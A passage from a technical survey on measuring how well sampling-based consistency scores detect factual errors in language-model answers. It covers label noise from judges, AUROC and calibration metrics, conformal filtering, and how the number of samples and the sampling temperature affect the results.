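| Token probabilities weighted by relevance | 6% | 6% |

Of the methods in this table, semantic entropy is the most similar to consistency scores, and its apparent success rate more than doubled. This matters even when nobody cheats, because a researcher who tries a few cut-offs and keeps the one with the clearest results is doing a mild version of the same search.

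Some of the disagreement between rules arose because the standard implementations of two common overlap measures, ROUGE-2 and BLEU, return zero when the answer or the reference is shorter than the runs of words they compare. Those runs are up to two words long for ROUGE-2 and up to four for BLEU, and most of the reference answers had only one or two words.

### Averaging over several judges

To reduce the effect of wrong labels in question answering, Ielanskyi and colleagues propose labeling the answers several times with different judge models and prompts, computing AUROC separately for each set of labels, and averaging the results. With a single judge, the standard deviation of the measured AUROC reached 0.04, or roughly plus or minus 0.08 at 95% confidence, which is as large as many differences between methods. Using four judges halved the standard deviation, and using more than about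 ten reduced it little further. The judging for the whole study cost about $40, although long answers with 25 claims each would cost more to judge.

The standard deviation halved because the researchers averaged results from four judges drawn at random from a fixed pool, and averaging four independent draws from any pool has this effect. Averaging protects against an unlucky or convenient choice of judge, but it does not bring the result closer to the one correct labels would give. If every judge mislabels a random 10% of a balanced test, a true AUROC of 0.80 will come out at about 0.74 for each judge, and the average will also be about 0.74.

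Taking a majority vote on each label first would do more to reduce random errors. If five judges each mislabel 10% of claims independently, the majority mislabels fewer than 1%, and AUROC recovers to about 0.795. But judges who read the same reference text do not err independently, and neither voting nor averaging helps with facts that the text omits.

A small change in results after switching annotators is only mildly reassuring. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (2025) used 224 long answers to test detectors that read a model's internal states. When Claude Opus 4 replaced Claude Sonnet 4 as the annotator, AUROC rose by only about 0.01. This suggests that the choice between those two annotators hardly matters, but they are closely related models and could make the same labeling errors.

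Disagreement between judges can also help find bad labels. Of the 15 questions in one dataset on which their judges disagreed most, Ielanskyi and colleagues found that most had an obvious labelling problem. One asked what kodkods, margays and caracals are, and its reference answer was "(Wild) at", apparently a corrupted form of "wild cat". Sending the most disputed claims to a human would take little work and find some of the bad labels, though not those on which all the judges make the same mistake.

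### True facts that are missing from the source

For long answers, the main factor that affects both the labels and the agreement scores is probably how widely known a fact is. An obscure but true fact, like Marrane's flora, may be missing from both the Wikipedia article and most of the sampled responses. It is then wrongly labeled as an error, and its low agreement score counts as a success.

When a grader marks true claims false because the articles omit them, the effect on the measured result depends on those claims' scores. Suppose a test has 700 true and 300 false claims, and the grader's only errors are 70 true claims mislabeled this way. Suppose also that a random claim from the other 630 true ones has a 0.80 probability of outscoring a random claim from the 300 false ones.

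| How the 70 missing claims score | AUROC with correct labels | Measured AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Like the other true claims | 0.80 | 0.74 |
| Like the false claims | 0.77 | 0.80 |
| Below every other claim | 0.72 | 0.84 |

In the top row, the label errors are unrelated to the consistency score, and the measured AUROC shrinks as before. In the other two rows, the score is worse at predicting factual errors than in the top row, but its measured AUROC is higher. The best claim-level AUROCs that Bouchard and colleagues report range from 0.67 to 0.80, depending on the model and task, so a measurement error of this size would matter.

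There is good evidence that graders reject true claims that the source omits. For biographies, Amatya and colleagues' comparison of Wikipedia with web search and Zhao and colleagues' human audit both support this. For short answers, Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, compared automatic labels with human ones on 900 question–answer pairs. Their annotators could consult outside sources, unlike those in Santilli and colleagues' study, which therefore could not have detected this kind of error.

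Valjakka and colleagues found that when labeling rules required full support from the reference, most errors were correct answers labeled as hallucinated. This can happen when a correct answer adds a true detail that the reference lacks. For most combinations of judge and model, prompting the judge to assess factual correctness reduced this imbalance and brought its labels closer to the human labels. So the instructions given to a judge can matter more than the number of judges. Judges would still need a source to check obscure biographical claims.

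The omitted facts may also get low consistency scores, but this is much less certain. It is an inference that neither the short-answer studies nor Bouchard and colleagues' tests check. It seems likely for entailment scores, which treat a sample that doesn't mention a claim almost as if it contradicted the claim. But some omitted facts are well known. An actor's article may not say who directed a famous film, and the model may name the right director every time. Those claims would make consistency look worse at predicting errors than it is.

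If the inference is right, the wrong labels would also distort comparisons between consistency scores. A non-contradiction score counts silence as agreement, so it would rate an obscure true fact highly, which would count against it when the grader called the fact false. An entailment score would rate the same fact low, which would count in its favor. Some of entailment's lead over non-contradiction in Bouchard and colleagues' results could therefore come from wrong labels, although I would expect a lead even with correct labels, because non-contradiction also gives high scores to invented details that no sample contradicts.

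Obscure people cause a similar problem because their Wikipedia articles tend to be short and omit more of the true claims about them. The samples probably also agree less about these people. Together, these effects could raise a pooled AUROC even if the missing claims in each biography score no differently from the other true ones. A within-response AUROC avoids this problem, but obscure facts can still affect it.

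A fairly easy test could show whether wrong labels make the published AUROCs too low or too high. Researchers could take the claims that a Wikipedia-based grader labelled false, have people check them against sources beyond Wikipedia, and pick out the ones that turn out to be true. The published AUROCs are probably too low if those claims have consistency scores like the other true claims, and probably too high if they score like the false ones.

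## Whether a score can be read as a probability or used as a cut-off

AUROC measures only how well a score ranks claims. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, treat calibration as a separate requirement, under which about 80% of the answers scored 0.8 should be correct.

Squaring the scores of the six claims about Elsbeth Marrane leaves AUROC at 0.625 but changes their calibration. The score for the claim that she taught at Ghent falls from 0.8 to 0.64, and the two scores can't both be the probability that the claim is true.

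An editor who uses the scores only to decide which claims to check first can ignore calibration. Calibration matters to anyone who shows the scores to readers as percentages, or who decides in advance to delete every claim that scores below 0.7.

### ECE and the Brier score

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts claims into groups with similar scores and compares each group's average score with the share of its claims that are true:

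$$\text{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,\lvert o_k - e_k \rvert$$

Group $k$ has $n_k$ of the $N$ claims, an average score of $e_k$ and a true share of $o_k$. For Marrane, putting equal scores together gives four groups:

| Score | Claims | Share true | Gap | Gap × share of all claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 3 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| 0.8 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.03 |
| 0.4 | 1 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
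| 0.2 | 1 | 0.00 | 0.20 | 0.03 |

The last column adds up to an ECE of 0.33. With only two groups, above and below 0.5, ECE would be 0.20, and with a single group it would be 0.07. Wide groups make scores look better because overestimates and underestimates cancel out. Very narrow groups make them look worse because, with only one or two claims in each group, the share of claims that are true varies widely by chance, even if the scores are well calibrated. ECE values from two studies are therefore comparable only if the studies grouped claims in a similar way.

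A score can also have a perfect ECE without distinguishing true claims from false ones. Four of Marrane's six claims are true, so giving every claim a score of 0.67 produces an ECE of 0. The AUROC is only 0.5, because every pair of a true and a false claim is tied.

The Brier score avoids grouping. It is the average squared difference between the score $c_i$ and the truth label $t_i$, coded as 1 for true and 0 for false:

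$$\text{Brier} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (c_i - t_i)^2$$

Marrane's squared differences are 0, 0, 0.04, 0.36, 1 and 0.04, which average 0.24. Most of the total comes from the false claim about the Antwerp garden, which has a perfect score. Giving every claim a score of 0.67 would do slightly better, with an average of 0.22.

If the claims in each group have equal scores, the Brier score splits exactly into two parts:

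$$\text{Brier} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}(o_k - e_k)^2 + \sum_k \frac{n_k}{N}\,o_k(1-o_k)$$

The left-hand sum is the squared calibration error. The right-hand sum is the uncertainty that remains because some groups mix true and false claims. For Marrane they are 0.13 and 0.11, while for the constant score they are 0 and 0.22. The consistency score separates true from false claims better than a constant does, but its calibration error more than cancels that advantage.

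### How well raw scores are calibrated

Bouchard and colleagues report an ECE of 0.10 to 0.15 for claim–response entailment on biographies, and slightly higher values on science and geography. A useful baseline for the Brier scores is $p(1-p)$, which is the result of giving every claim a score of $p$, where $p$ is the share of claims that are true.

| Model | Claims labelled true | ECE, entailment | Brier, entailment | Brier, constant score |
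|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 72% | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.20 |
| Gemini-2.5-Pro | 73% | 0.12 | 0.19 | 0.20 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 65% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| GPT-4o | 79% | 0.15 | 0.19 | 0.16 |
| Llama-4 | 69% | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.22 |

Entailment ranked GPT-4o's claims clearly better than chance, but ignoring the samples and giving every claim a 79% probability of being correct would have produced better probabilities. This constant score is harder to beat when the model is more accurate.

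Three of the graph measures (PageRank, betweenness and Laplacian centrality) had expected calibration errors (ECEs) between 0.59 and 0.78, mostly because of the scale of their scores. PageRank gives a typical claim a score of about 0.01, and 72% of Gemini-2.5-Flash's claims were true, so the gap between score and accuracy is about 0.71, which is the ECE that Bouchard and colleagues report. GPT-4o had the worst PageRank calibration because its claims were true most often. Closeness, which uses more of the range from 0 to 1, had an ECE of 0.09 to 0.21.

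The published ECE of 0.61 for non-contradiction on Llama-4's biographies looks like a mistake. The values for the other models range from 0.16 to 0.27. Non-contradiction counts omissions as agreement, so any errors in its scores should be on the high side. But scores that are too high can't produce an ECE above the share of false claims, which is about 0.31 for Llama-4.

*Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) found similar values for the simple support share. With 20 samples and seven open models, ECE was 0.10 to 0.14 on biographies and 0.06 to 0.09 on LongFact, a set of questions on 38 topics. Larger models did not have lower ECE than smaller ones from the same family. The study cites an ECE of about 0.01 as typical of a well-calibrated model.

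Calibration was much worse with an alternative score that ignores samples omitting the claim and divides the number of supporting samples by the number that either support or contradict it. ECE on biographies rose to between 0.37 and 0.42 for the three models tested. Under this rule, an invented medal gets a perfect score if one sample mentions it and none contradicts it.

A method can also be better calibrated than another but worse at ranking claims. On LongFact, Llama3-8B's ratings of its confidence in each claim, from 0 to 10, had an ECE of 0.035 and an AUROC of 0.67, while the support share had an ECE of 0.085 and an AUROC of 0.77. Scores averaged over whole answers were better calibrated than scores for single claims, probably because errors in opposite directions cancel out, so good calibration for whole answers is weak evidence that the individual scores can be trusted.

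### Recalibrating on labelled claims

Someone with labelled claims can correct the scores afterwards. *Multi-group Uncertainty Quantification for Long-form Text Generation* (Liu and Wu, 2024) compares two standard methods for doing this.

Histogram binning groups claims with similar scores and replaces each group's score with the share of its claims that are true. On Marrane's biography, this would turn a score of 1.0 into 0.67, which is sensible, but it would also turn 0.4 into 1 because the only claim with that score happens to be true. The method therefore needs many labelled claims in each group.

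Platt scaling fits a smooth curve to all the labelled claims instead:

$$\hat{p}(s) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(\lambda_0 + \lambda_1 c(s))}}$$

It has only two numbers to estimate, $\lambda_0$ and $\lambda_1$, so it needs less data. If $\lambda_1$ is positive, the claims stay in the same order and AUROC doesn't change.

Liu and Wu tested both on biographies of 8,541 people, using 80% of the people for recalibration and the rest for testing. For Llama 2's support shares, Platt scaling cut the squared calibration error from 0.32 to 0.0002, which means the typical gap fell from about 0.57 to 0.015. The raw scores were much further off than in the other studies, perhaps because Liu and Wu used different software to match claims with samples. The Brier score also fell by about 0.32, from 0.475 to 0.152, so nearly all of its improvement came from better calibration. Recalibration did not make the scores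 better at telling true claims from false ones.

The correction also worked much less well for some groups of people. Liu and Wu formed 77 overlapping subgroups from attributes such as sex, used alone and in pairs. In the worst subgroup, the squared error after Platt scaling was 0.058, or a typical gap of 0.24. That squared error was about 263 times the overall figure. Adding subgroup membership to the fitted curve reduced the worst case to 0.006, so random variation in small subgroups probably explains little of the original error.

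This can happen because claims with the same score can differ in accuracy from one subject to another. Suppose 90% of claims scored 0.6 are true for well-documented people, but only 50% are true for obscure people. If the labelled data has equal numbers of these claims from each group, recalibration turns 0.6 into 0.7, which is too low for well-documented people and too high for obscure ones. Claims on a topic missing from the labelled data may have a different accuracy at that score. Liu and Wu did not test new topics, and their subgroup correction requires knowing the relevant groups and having labelled data for each.

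Recalibration also reproduces the grader's mistakes. Scores recalibrated on VeriScore's labels for Llama-3.1-8B's biographies would average 0.35, although evidence probably supported more than half of the claims. The scores would be good estimates of the probability that VeriScore accepts a claim, but much too low as estimates of the probability that the claim is true.

### Moving a cut-off to new data

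A cut-off turns a score into a decision to keep or delete a claim. Bouchard and colleagues used Llama-4's claims to test whether a cut-off chosen on one dataset works on another. They chose the cut-off that maximized F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, treating true claims as the class to find. The bottom row of this table is a baseline calculated from Llama-4's overall accuracy.

| Cut-off for entailment scores | F1 on biographies | F1 on science and geography |
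|---|---|---|
| Chosen on the same dataset | 0.840 | 0.844 |
| Chosen on the other dataset | 0.812 | 0.829 |
| None: keep every claim | about 0.81 | about 0.85 |

They conclude that cut-offs transfer with little loss, and F1 does drop by less than 0.03. But on biographies that drop is as large as the entire gain from using a cut-off, and on science and geography even the best cut-off did no better than keeping every claim. When most claims are true, keeping nearly all of them gives a high F1, so this test provides little evidence about whether a transferred cut-off still catches errors.

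A cut-off chosen for one scoring method often works poorly for another. On biographies, applying closeness's cut-off to entailment scores lowered F1 from 0.840 to 0.757. On sentences, applying the cut-off chosen for the similarity of question answers to entailment scores lowered F1 from 0.625 to 0.403. The methods' scores fall in different parts of the scale. PageRank's are so low that a cut-off of 0.5 would delete practically every claim.

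Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2025) used a more demanding measure in *Reconsidering LLM Uncertainty Estimation Methods in the Wild*, though on short answers. They chose cut-offs meant to catch a target share of wrong answers, measured how far the share actually caught was from the target, and averaged this error over all targets from 0 to 100%. They tested Llama-3-8B on trivia questions from TriviaQA.

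| Method | Tuned on TriviaQA | Tuned on other factual questions | Tuned on maths problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average similarity between answers | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.17 |
| Sum of eigenvalues of the similarity graph | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.19 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.04 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Stated confidence | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The two similarity methods transferred well between sets of factual questions, but not from maths to trivia. With an error of 0.17, a cut-off meant to catch 80% of wrong answers might catch only 63%, or catch nearly all of them but also remove many correct answers. Setting the cut-off with a few hundred labelled examples from the intended use is safer than reusing one from a different task.

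### Deleting the lower-scoring claims

A researcher can avoid choosing a cut-off score by deleting a fixed share of claims, lowest scores first. This requires no labels. Removing the lower-scoring half of Gemini-2.5-Flash's biography claims raised accuracy from 72% to about 90%. A language model then rewrites the remaining claims as continuous text.

Filtering makes the biography more accurate but shortens it from 22 claims to about 11, and the true claims it removes tend to be the more specific ones. *Atomic Calibration of LLMs in Long-Form Generations* observes that general statements, such as that a person is famous, recur across samples and therefore score highly, while specific facts about a career vary more from one sample to the next.

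Drawing claims from all the samples can recover some detail. The same study pooled claims from five responses per question and kept those with high scores, using a score that combined agreement with the model's own judgement. The share of true claims was 3 to 7 percentage points higher than in the original answers. This gain is smaller than the 18 points above, but the two results are hard to compare because the models, scores and cut-offs differed.

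Bouchard and colleagues warn that filtered text looks more confident because readers can't see which claims were removed, so their software also reports the original response and every claim's score. The remaining errors still matter. If a filtered biography contained 11 claims, each with a 90% chance of being true independently of the others, it would have only about a 31% chance of being entirely correct.

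### Conformal filtering

Mohri and Hashimoto (2024), in *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees*, choose a cut-off that controls this last figure. A user picks an acceptable error rate $\alpha$, such as 0.2, and the method guarantees that at least $1-\alpha$ of filtered answers contain no false claims. It works like this:

1. Generate answers to $n$ prompts, score their claims and label each one true or false.
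2. For each answer, note the highest score that any false claim received.
3. Sort these $n$ values from lowest to highest and take the one at position $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$, where the brackets mean rounding up.
4. In new answers, keep only claims that score above this value.

Suppose a researcher labels nine biographies, and the highest-scoring false claims in each have scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.4, 0.4, 0.6, 0.6, 0.8, 0.8 and 1. For $\alpha = 0.2$ the position is $10 \times 0.8 = 8$, so the cut-off is the eighth-lowest score, 0.8.

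The proof is short. Add the new biography's highest false score to the list of nine. If the new biography comes from the same source as the others, this score is equally likely to take any of the ten positions. It therefore has at least an 8 in 10 chance of being no higher than the eighth value on the original list, in which case the filter removes every false claim. In general,

$$1-\alpha \;\le\; \Pr(\text{all kept claims are true}) \;\le\; 1-\alpha+\frac{1}{n+1}$$

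The upper limit requires that no two answers have the same value, so Mohri and Hashimoto break ties with a little random noise. The lower limit holds for any scoring method, even random numbers, but reaching it with a poor score means deleting far more true claims.

The cut-off of 0.8 keeps the claims that Marrane was a botanist, that she was Belgian, and that she directed the garden in Antwerp. The last claim is false, but the guarantee still holds because it allows errors in one biography out of five. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the cut-off becomes the ninth value, which is 1. No claim can score above 1, so every biography comes out empty and therefore contains no errors.

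Mohri and Hashimoto scored each claim in GPT-4's answers by how many of five further sampled answers contained it, and used the model's stated confidence to break ties. On 50 biography prompts, removing low-scoring claims raised the share of answers with no false claims from about 25% to about 80%, while keeping around half of the claims.

#### When the guarantee holds

The guarantee holds on average over many prompts and many possible sets of labelled answers. Mohri and Hashimoto repeatedly split their data in half, using 25 prompts to set the cut-off and 25 to test it. The average result matched the target, but individual splits varied with a standard deviation of about 0.09. Some of that variation comes from testing on only 25 prompts, but a user who labels 25 answers once could easily end up several points below an 80% target.

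A cut-off can also meet its target on average but miss it for particular kinds of subjects. Liu and Wu found that the share of fully correct answers was almost exactly on target across all their biographies, but within subgroups it missed the target by up to 10 percentage points on average. Using subgroup information to set the cut-offs reduced these errors, though it improved calibration more.

The mathematical assumption is exchangeability, meaning the labelled prompts and the new one were equally likely to arrive in any order. Using a different model, topic or claim splitter can break this assumption. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, tested this with scores based on reference texts or stated confidence instead of agreement between samples. When they set the cut-off using GPT-4's claims and applied it to an open model's claims, the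 share of fully correct answers could fall below the target, especially on maths problems. The share also dropped sharply when they replaced some true claims with plausible false ones. Adding similar false claims to the labelled data brought it back to the target, but many more answers were empty.

Chen and colleagues therefore recommend reporting how many answers still contain at least one claim, and how many of those answers are fully correct. Liu and Wu describe an alternative by Cherian and colleagues that is meant to guarantee that at least a given share of the claims is kept.

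Deleting claims one by one can also leave an answer that makes no sense, such as a proof in which a later step depends on one that the filter removed. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) addresses this by using a graph of which claims depend on which, and requiring the remaining claims to be coherent as well as factual. But *Though Language Models Err While They Strive* (2026) points out that the true dependencies may not be available in practice.

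#### What the labels add to the guarantee

Mohri and Hashimoto's theorem works with any definition of a true claim. If an automated fact-checker decides which claims are true, however, the guarantee covers only whether the fact-checker would accept them. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found extensive errors in earlier labels from crowd workers. They counted subjective claims as true, so the filter can keep a claim that nobody could verify.

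Wrong labels cause larger errors here than in recalibration, because a single claim determines each answer's highest false score. Suppose every sample repeats a true fact that the reference article omits. A grader that relies on the article labels the fact false, and that answer's highest false score becomes 1. If this happens in more than about a fifth of the labelled answers, a filter with $\alpha = 0.2$ deletes every claim.

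Labels that count false claims as true make a guarantee overstate accuracy. About 3% of the claims VeriScore accepted were wrong. If that rate also applied to high-scoring claims and the mistakes were independent, only about 74% of answers with ten accepted claims would be entirely true. In that case, a 90% guarantee based on these labels would hold well under 90% of the time when checked against the facts.

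## How many samples are needed

Each extra sample requires more computation, so users want no more than they need. With too few samples, a consistency score ranks claims only coarsely and varies by chance between sets of samples.

### Ties and random error

A support share from $m$ samples can take only $m+1$ values, so a small $m$ creates many ties, which AUROC scores as random guesses. At least 7 of the 25 claims in an answer must share a score with three samples, and at least 3 must with ten. Averaging a classifier's probabilities breaks most of these ties, but the resulting order partly reflects noise in the classifier.

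The support share is also only an estimate. Let $p$ be the probability that a new response to the same prompt would support the claim. The share observed in $m$ independent samples has a standard error of

$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{m}}$$

The standard error is largest at $p = 0.5$, where it is 0.22 for 5 samples, 0.16 for 10 and 0.11 for 20. Halving it takes four times as many samples.

For Elsbeth Marrane, two of the five samples support the true claim about her flora, and one supports the false year of death. Suppose the probabilities that a sample supports these claims are 0.4 and 0.2, and that support for one is unrelated to support for the other. A new set of five samples would give the false claim more support than the true one about 14% of the time, and equal support about 21% of the time. With 20 samples, each would happen about 5% of the time.

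Random error also affects calibration. A claim with $p = 0.8$ has a 33% chance of a perfect score with five samples, but an 11% chance with ten. This may be why calibration keeps improving after AUROC levels off. In *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026), a Llama model answered short questions, with 5 to 25 samples per question. Over that range, AUROC barely changed while calibration error fell, though the gains started to level off at about ten samples.

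### Why more samples can't fix a repeated error

More samples bring the support share closer to $p$, but they don't change $p$. If a model makes a false claim in every response, the claim scores 1 whether there are five samples or five hundred.

A hypothetical test shows how this limits AUROC. Half of the true claims appear in every response ($p = 1$), and the other half have $p = 0.6$. Of the false claims, 70% are unstable guesses with $p = 0.2$, and 30% are errors that the model always repeats ($p = 1$).

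| Samples | AUROC against unstable guesses | AUROC against repeated errors | Overall AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.68 |
| 3 | 0.92 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| 5 | 0.95 | 0.27 | 0.75 |
| 10 | 0.99 | 0.25 | 0.77 |
| 20 | 1.00 | 0.25 | 0.77 |

Extra samples separate true claims from unstable guesses almost perfectly, but they make true claims slightly harder to distinguish from repeated errors. A true claim with $p = 0.6$ often ties with a repeated error when there is one sample, but almost always scores lower than the error when there are 20. Even with unlimited samples, the overall AUROC would stay below 0.78.

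### Gains measured on long answers

The clearest results for long answers come from Bouchard and colleagues, who varied the number of samples, $m$, from 1 to 10 when comparing claims with whole responses. Going from one sample to three raised AUROC by about 0.05 to 0.07. Samples beyond five usually added less than 0.01, and they conclude that five are typically enough.

That advice has limits, because Bouchard and colleagues used a single temperature and did not vary $m$ for the graph-based scores or for questions about claims. Scores that were close to chance gained little or nothing from extra samples. The study's AUROC also appears to pool claims about different people. A few samples may be enough to tell a well-known subject from an obscure one, but not to rank the claims within one biography, so a within-response AUROC could keep rising for longer as samples are added.

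Manakul and colleagues tested up to 20 samples and also found diminishing gains. When ChatGPT gave the yes-or-no verdicts, the Spearman correlation between a passage's score and its human grade rose only from 0.76 with 4 samples to 0.78 with 20. This correlation probably understates how much extra samples help in finding individual errors, because averaging the scores of a passage's roughly eight sentences already cancels some of the random error.

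The version of SelfCheckGPT based on word counts needed the most samples before its performance levelled off. This is probably because it has to estimate how often the model would use each word, and a name or date may appear only once or twice in a few responses.

Zhang and colleagues found that LUQ's scores for whole biographies also tracked factuality better with more samples, and Fan and colleagues report the same trend for IUQ. SeSE, another black-box method, needs only a modest number of samples for both short and long answers, according to its 2025 paper.

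However, using more than five samples can still help in some settings. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Function-Calling* (2026) tested a form of semantic entropy on commands that models write for other programs. Going from 10 samples to 30 raised AUROC by about 0.01 to 0.03, and going to 40 raised it no further.

### Agreement and stated confidence in reasoning models

Reasoning models produce long intermediate working for every sample, so extra samples take more compute. *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models* compares three uncertainty scores for three open models on 17 sets of questions. It scores final answers, mostly multiple-choice letters and numbers, not claims in long text.

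Agreement is the share of samples that give the most common answer. Stated confidence is the model's rating of its own answer, averaged over the samples that gave the most common answer. The combined score is the average of agreement and stated confidence. This table shows each score's AUROC by the total number of samples.

| Questions | Score | 1 | 2 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Agreement | – | 0.706 | 0.761 | 0.794 |
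| Maths | Stated confidence | 0.713 | 0.734 | 0.797 | 0.814 |
| Maths | Combined | – | 0.842 | 0.868 | 0.884 |
| Science and related subjects | Agreement | – | 0.666 | 0.732 | 0.755 |
| Science and related subjects | Stated confidence | 0.738 | 0.758 | 0.779 | 0.783 |
| Science and related subjects | Combined | – | 0.802 | 0.815 | 0.820 |
| Humanities and other | Agreement | – | 0.633 | 0.693 | 0.713 |
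| Humanities and other | Stated confidence | 0.685 | 0.704 | 0.723 | 0.726 |
| Humanities and other | Combined | – | 0.749 | 0.764 | 0.770 |

These totals include the answer being scored, so two samples here correspond to $m = 1$ in the tests on biographies. Agreement has no entry for one sample because a single answer always agrees with itself.

The combined score with two samples beat either agreement or stated confidence alone with eight. This is probably partly because two answers can only agree or disagree, so many questions tie on agreement, and stated confidence can break those ties. The study also found that agreement and stated confidence ranked questions more similarly as the number of samples grew, which is consistent with the combined score improving less with each added sample.

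Agreement improved by another 0.02 to 0.03 between five and eight samples, more than Bouchard and colleagues usually saw beyond five. It is unclear whether combining it with stated confidence would help as much with long answers. Here, stated confidence beat agreement on average at every number of samples, but when Bouchard and colleagues tested biographies, it did worse than entailment for every model.

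### Temperature changes what the samples measure

Temperature changes $p$. If a model is choosing among three possible years for a person's death, the choice depends on one token, and the probabilities at temperature 1 are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, then five samples will all give the most likely year about 8% of the time. This rises to 29% at temperature 0.5 and 74% at 0.25. At low temperature, a guess can therefore produce agreement as high as a known fact would, and drawing more samples at the same temperature only gives a more precise estimate of that agreement.

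Very high temperatures cause a different problem, because the model's answers start to vary even on facts it usually gets right. Zhang and colleagues tested three models and found that LUQ's correlation with factuality was weak at low temperatures, rose with temperature, and then levelled off or fell. They suggest that when responses are very diverse, too many sentences lack support from the other responses.

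The function-calling study found a similar pattern. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 reduced AUROC by up to 0.09, while raising it to 1.5 increased AUROC by up to 0.04, but raising it further erased that gain. Choosing a better temperature could therefore improve AUROC as much as tripling the number of samples, without extra responses.

Small tests can make the best temperature hard to identify. In *Inv-Entropy* (2025), LUQ had an AUROC of 0.57 at temperature 0.3, 0.74 at 0.7, 0.65 at 1 and 0.77 at 1.4. Each figure has a margin of about 0.05 or 0.06, so the poor result at 0.3 is fairly convincing, but the dip at 1 may be due to chance.

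*Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume* (2026) notes that a user can generate the original response at a low temperature and the samples at a higher one, as Manakul and colleagues did. Most of the methods it compares performed best when the samples were drawn at a temperature near 1.

### Beam search for short answers

Random sampling often produces the same short answer several times. *Don't Throw Away Your Beams* (Fadeeva, Goloburda and colleagues, 2025) sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions. When answers were two to four tokens long, about 30% to 50% of the samples repeated an earlier one.

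They replaced random sampling with beam search, which extends several partial answers at once and keeps the $M$ most probable after each token. It ends with $M$ different answers. Because unlikely answers would otherwise count as much as likely ones, each answer $b_i$ gets a weight based on its probability:

$$w_i = \frac{p(b_i)}{\sum_{j=1}^{M} p(b_j)}$$

The consistency score is the weighted average of the answers' similarity to the original. Across six models and six question sets, beam search with ten candidates improved this score's average PRR for every model, by 0.001 to 0.046. On trivia questions, beam search levelled off at about five candidates, while random sampling improved more slowly and remained less effective.

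The advantage disappeared for answers of about seven tokens or more, and their theory helps explain why. The standard error of random sampling is at most $1/(2\sqrt{M})$. Beam search has no random error, but it ignores every answer outside its list. If the listed answers have a total probability of $B$, the resulting error is at most $1-B$. Beam search is therefore sure to have the smaller expected squared error when

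$$B > 1 - \frac{1}{2\sqrt{M}}$$

Ten candidates must together cover more than 84% of the probability to meet this condition. About 23% of the trivia questions met it, although beam search can also do better when it is not met. Ten complete biographies would cover almost none of the possible biographies, and the ten most probable might differ by only a few words. Beam search also needs token probabilities, so it is not a black-box method in this form.

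Repeated answers in random sampling still provide some information. If a model gives the same year in eight of ten samples, the repetition is evidence that the year has a high probability. Beam search saves computation by reading that probability directly.

### Dividing a budget between samples and prompts

The number of samples per prompt affects how well a score ranks claims, but how precisely a test measures that ranking depends on the number of prompts and labelled claims. Twenty samples for each of 30 biographies may produce good scores, but the AUROC will still be uncertain because 30 people are a small and possibly unusual group. Adding claims from the same biographies reduces this uncertainty less than adding biographies of new people.

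The reasoning-model study shows that agreement's AUROC is less stable on a small test. With five samples, its standard deviation was 0.011 on 1,351 maths questions but 0.079 on 60 competition problems. These figures come from redrawing the samples for the same questions, so they leave out the uncertainty from the choice of questions.

How to divide a fixed budget between prompts and samples depends mostly on the cost of labelling. The table shows how many prompts the budget for a test with 500 prompts and ten samples each would buy with other numbers of samples, if every long answer costs the same to generate and compare. The percentages are the approximate change in the width of the confidence interval for AUROC, assuming that the width is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of prompts.

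| Samples per prompt | Prompts if labels are almost free | Prompts if labelling one answer costs as much as generating 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 916 (26% narrower) | 596 (8% narrower) |
| 10 | 500 | 500 |
| 20 | 261 (38% wider) | 378 (15% wider) |

When labels are automatic and cheap, it is better to use five samples per prompt and more prompts, because Bouchard and colleagues gained little from going beyond five. Human checking of the kind Min and colleagues paid for would usually cost far more than generating 20 answers. With human labels, using fewer samples therefore saves too little to pay for many new prompts, so ten or more samples per prompt is reasonable.

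A researcher testing a score for practical use should use the number of samples that its users can generate. An AUROC measured with ten samples will probably be too high for a service that draws three. To choose that number, the researcher can generate 20 samples for each of a small set of labelled prompts, repeatedly draw subsets of 1, 3, 5 and 10 from them, and see where AUROC stops rising. This pilot needs no extra labels, because the original responses and their claims stay the same.

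## Results on biographies and other encyclopedic facts

Most tests of consistency scores on long answers use biographies, because researchers can check them against Wikipedia articles. In all the studies below, consistency scores separated true statements from false ones better than chance, by a margin that depended on the model, the subjects and how researchers compared the samples.

### Early tests, 2023 and 2024

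The first results, from 2023, come from Manakul and colleagues, who used 238 GPT-3 passages with 1,908 hand-labelled sentences. They chose subjects with long Wikipedia articles to avoid very obscure ones. The table gives AUPRC in percent for three tasks. "Invented" sentences are those the annotators judged entirely made up, and that column excludes the 32 passages in which every sentence was invented.

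| Score | False sentences | Invented sentences | True sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 73.0 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| GPT-3's average token probability | 83.2 | 38.9 | 54.0 |
| Similarity to the closest sampled sentence | 82.0 | 46.0 | 44.2 |
| Rarest word, counted across the samples | 85.6 | 41.0 | 58.5 |
| Entailment classifier | 92.5 | 45.2 | 66.1 |
| ChatGPT's yes-or-no verdicts | 93.4 | 53.2 | 67.1 |
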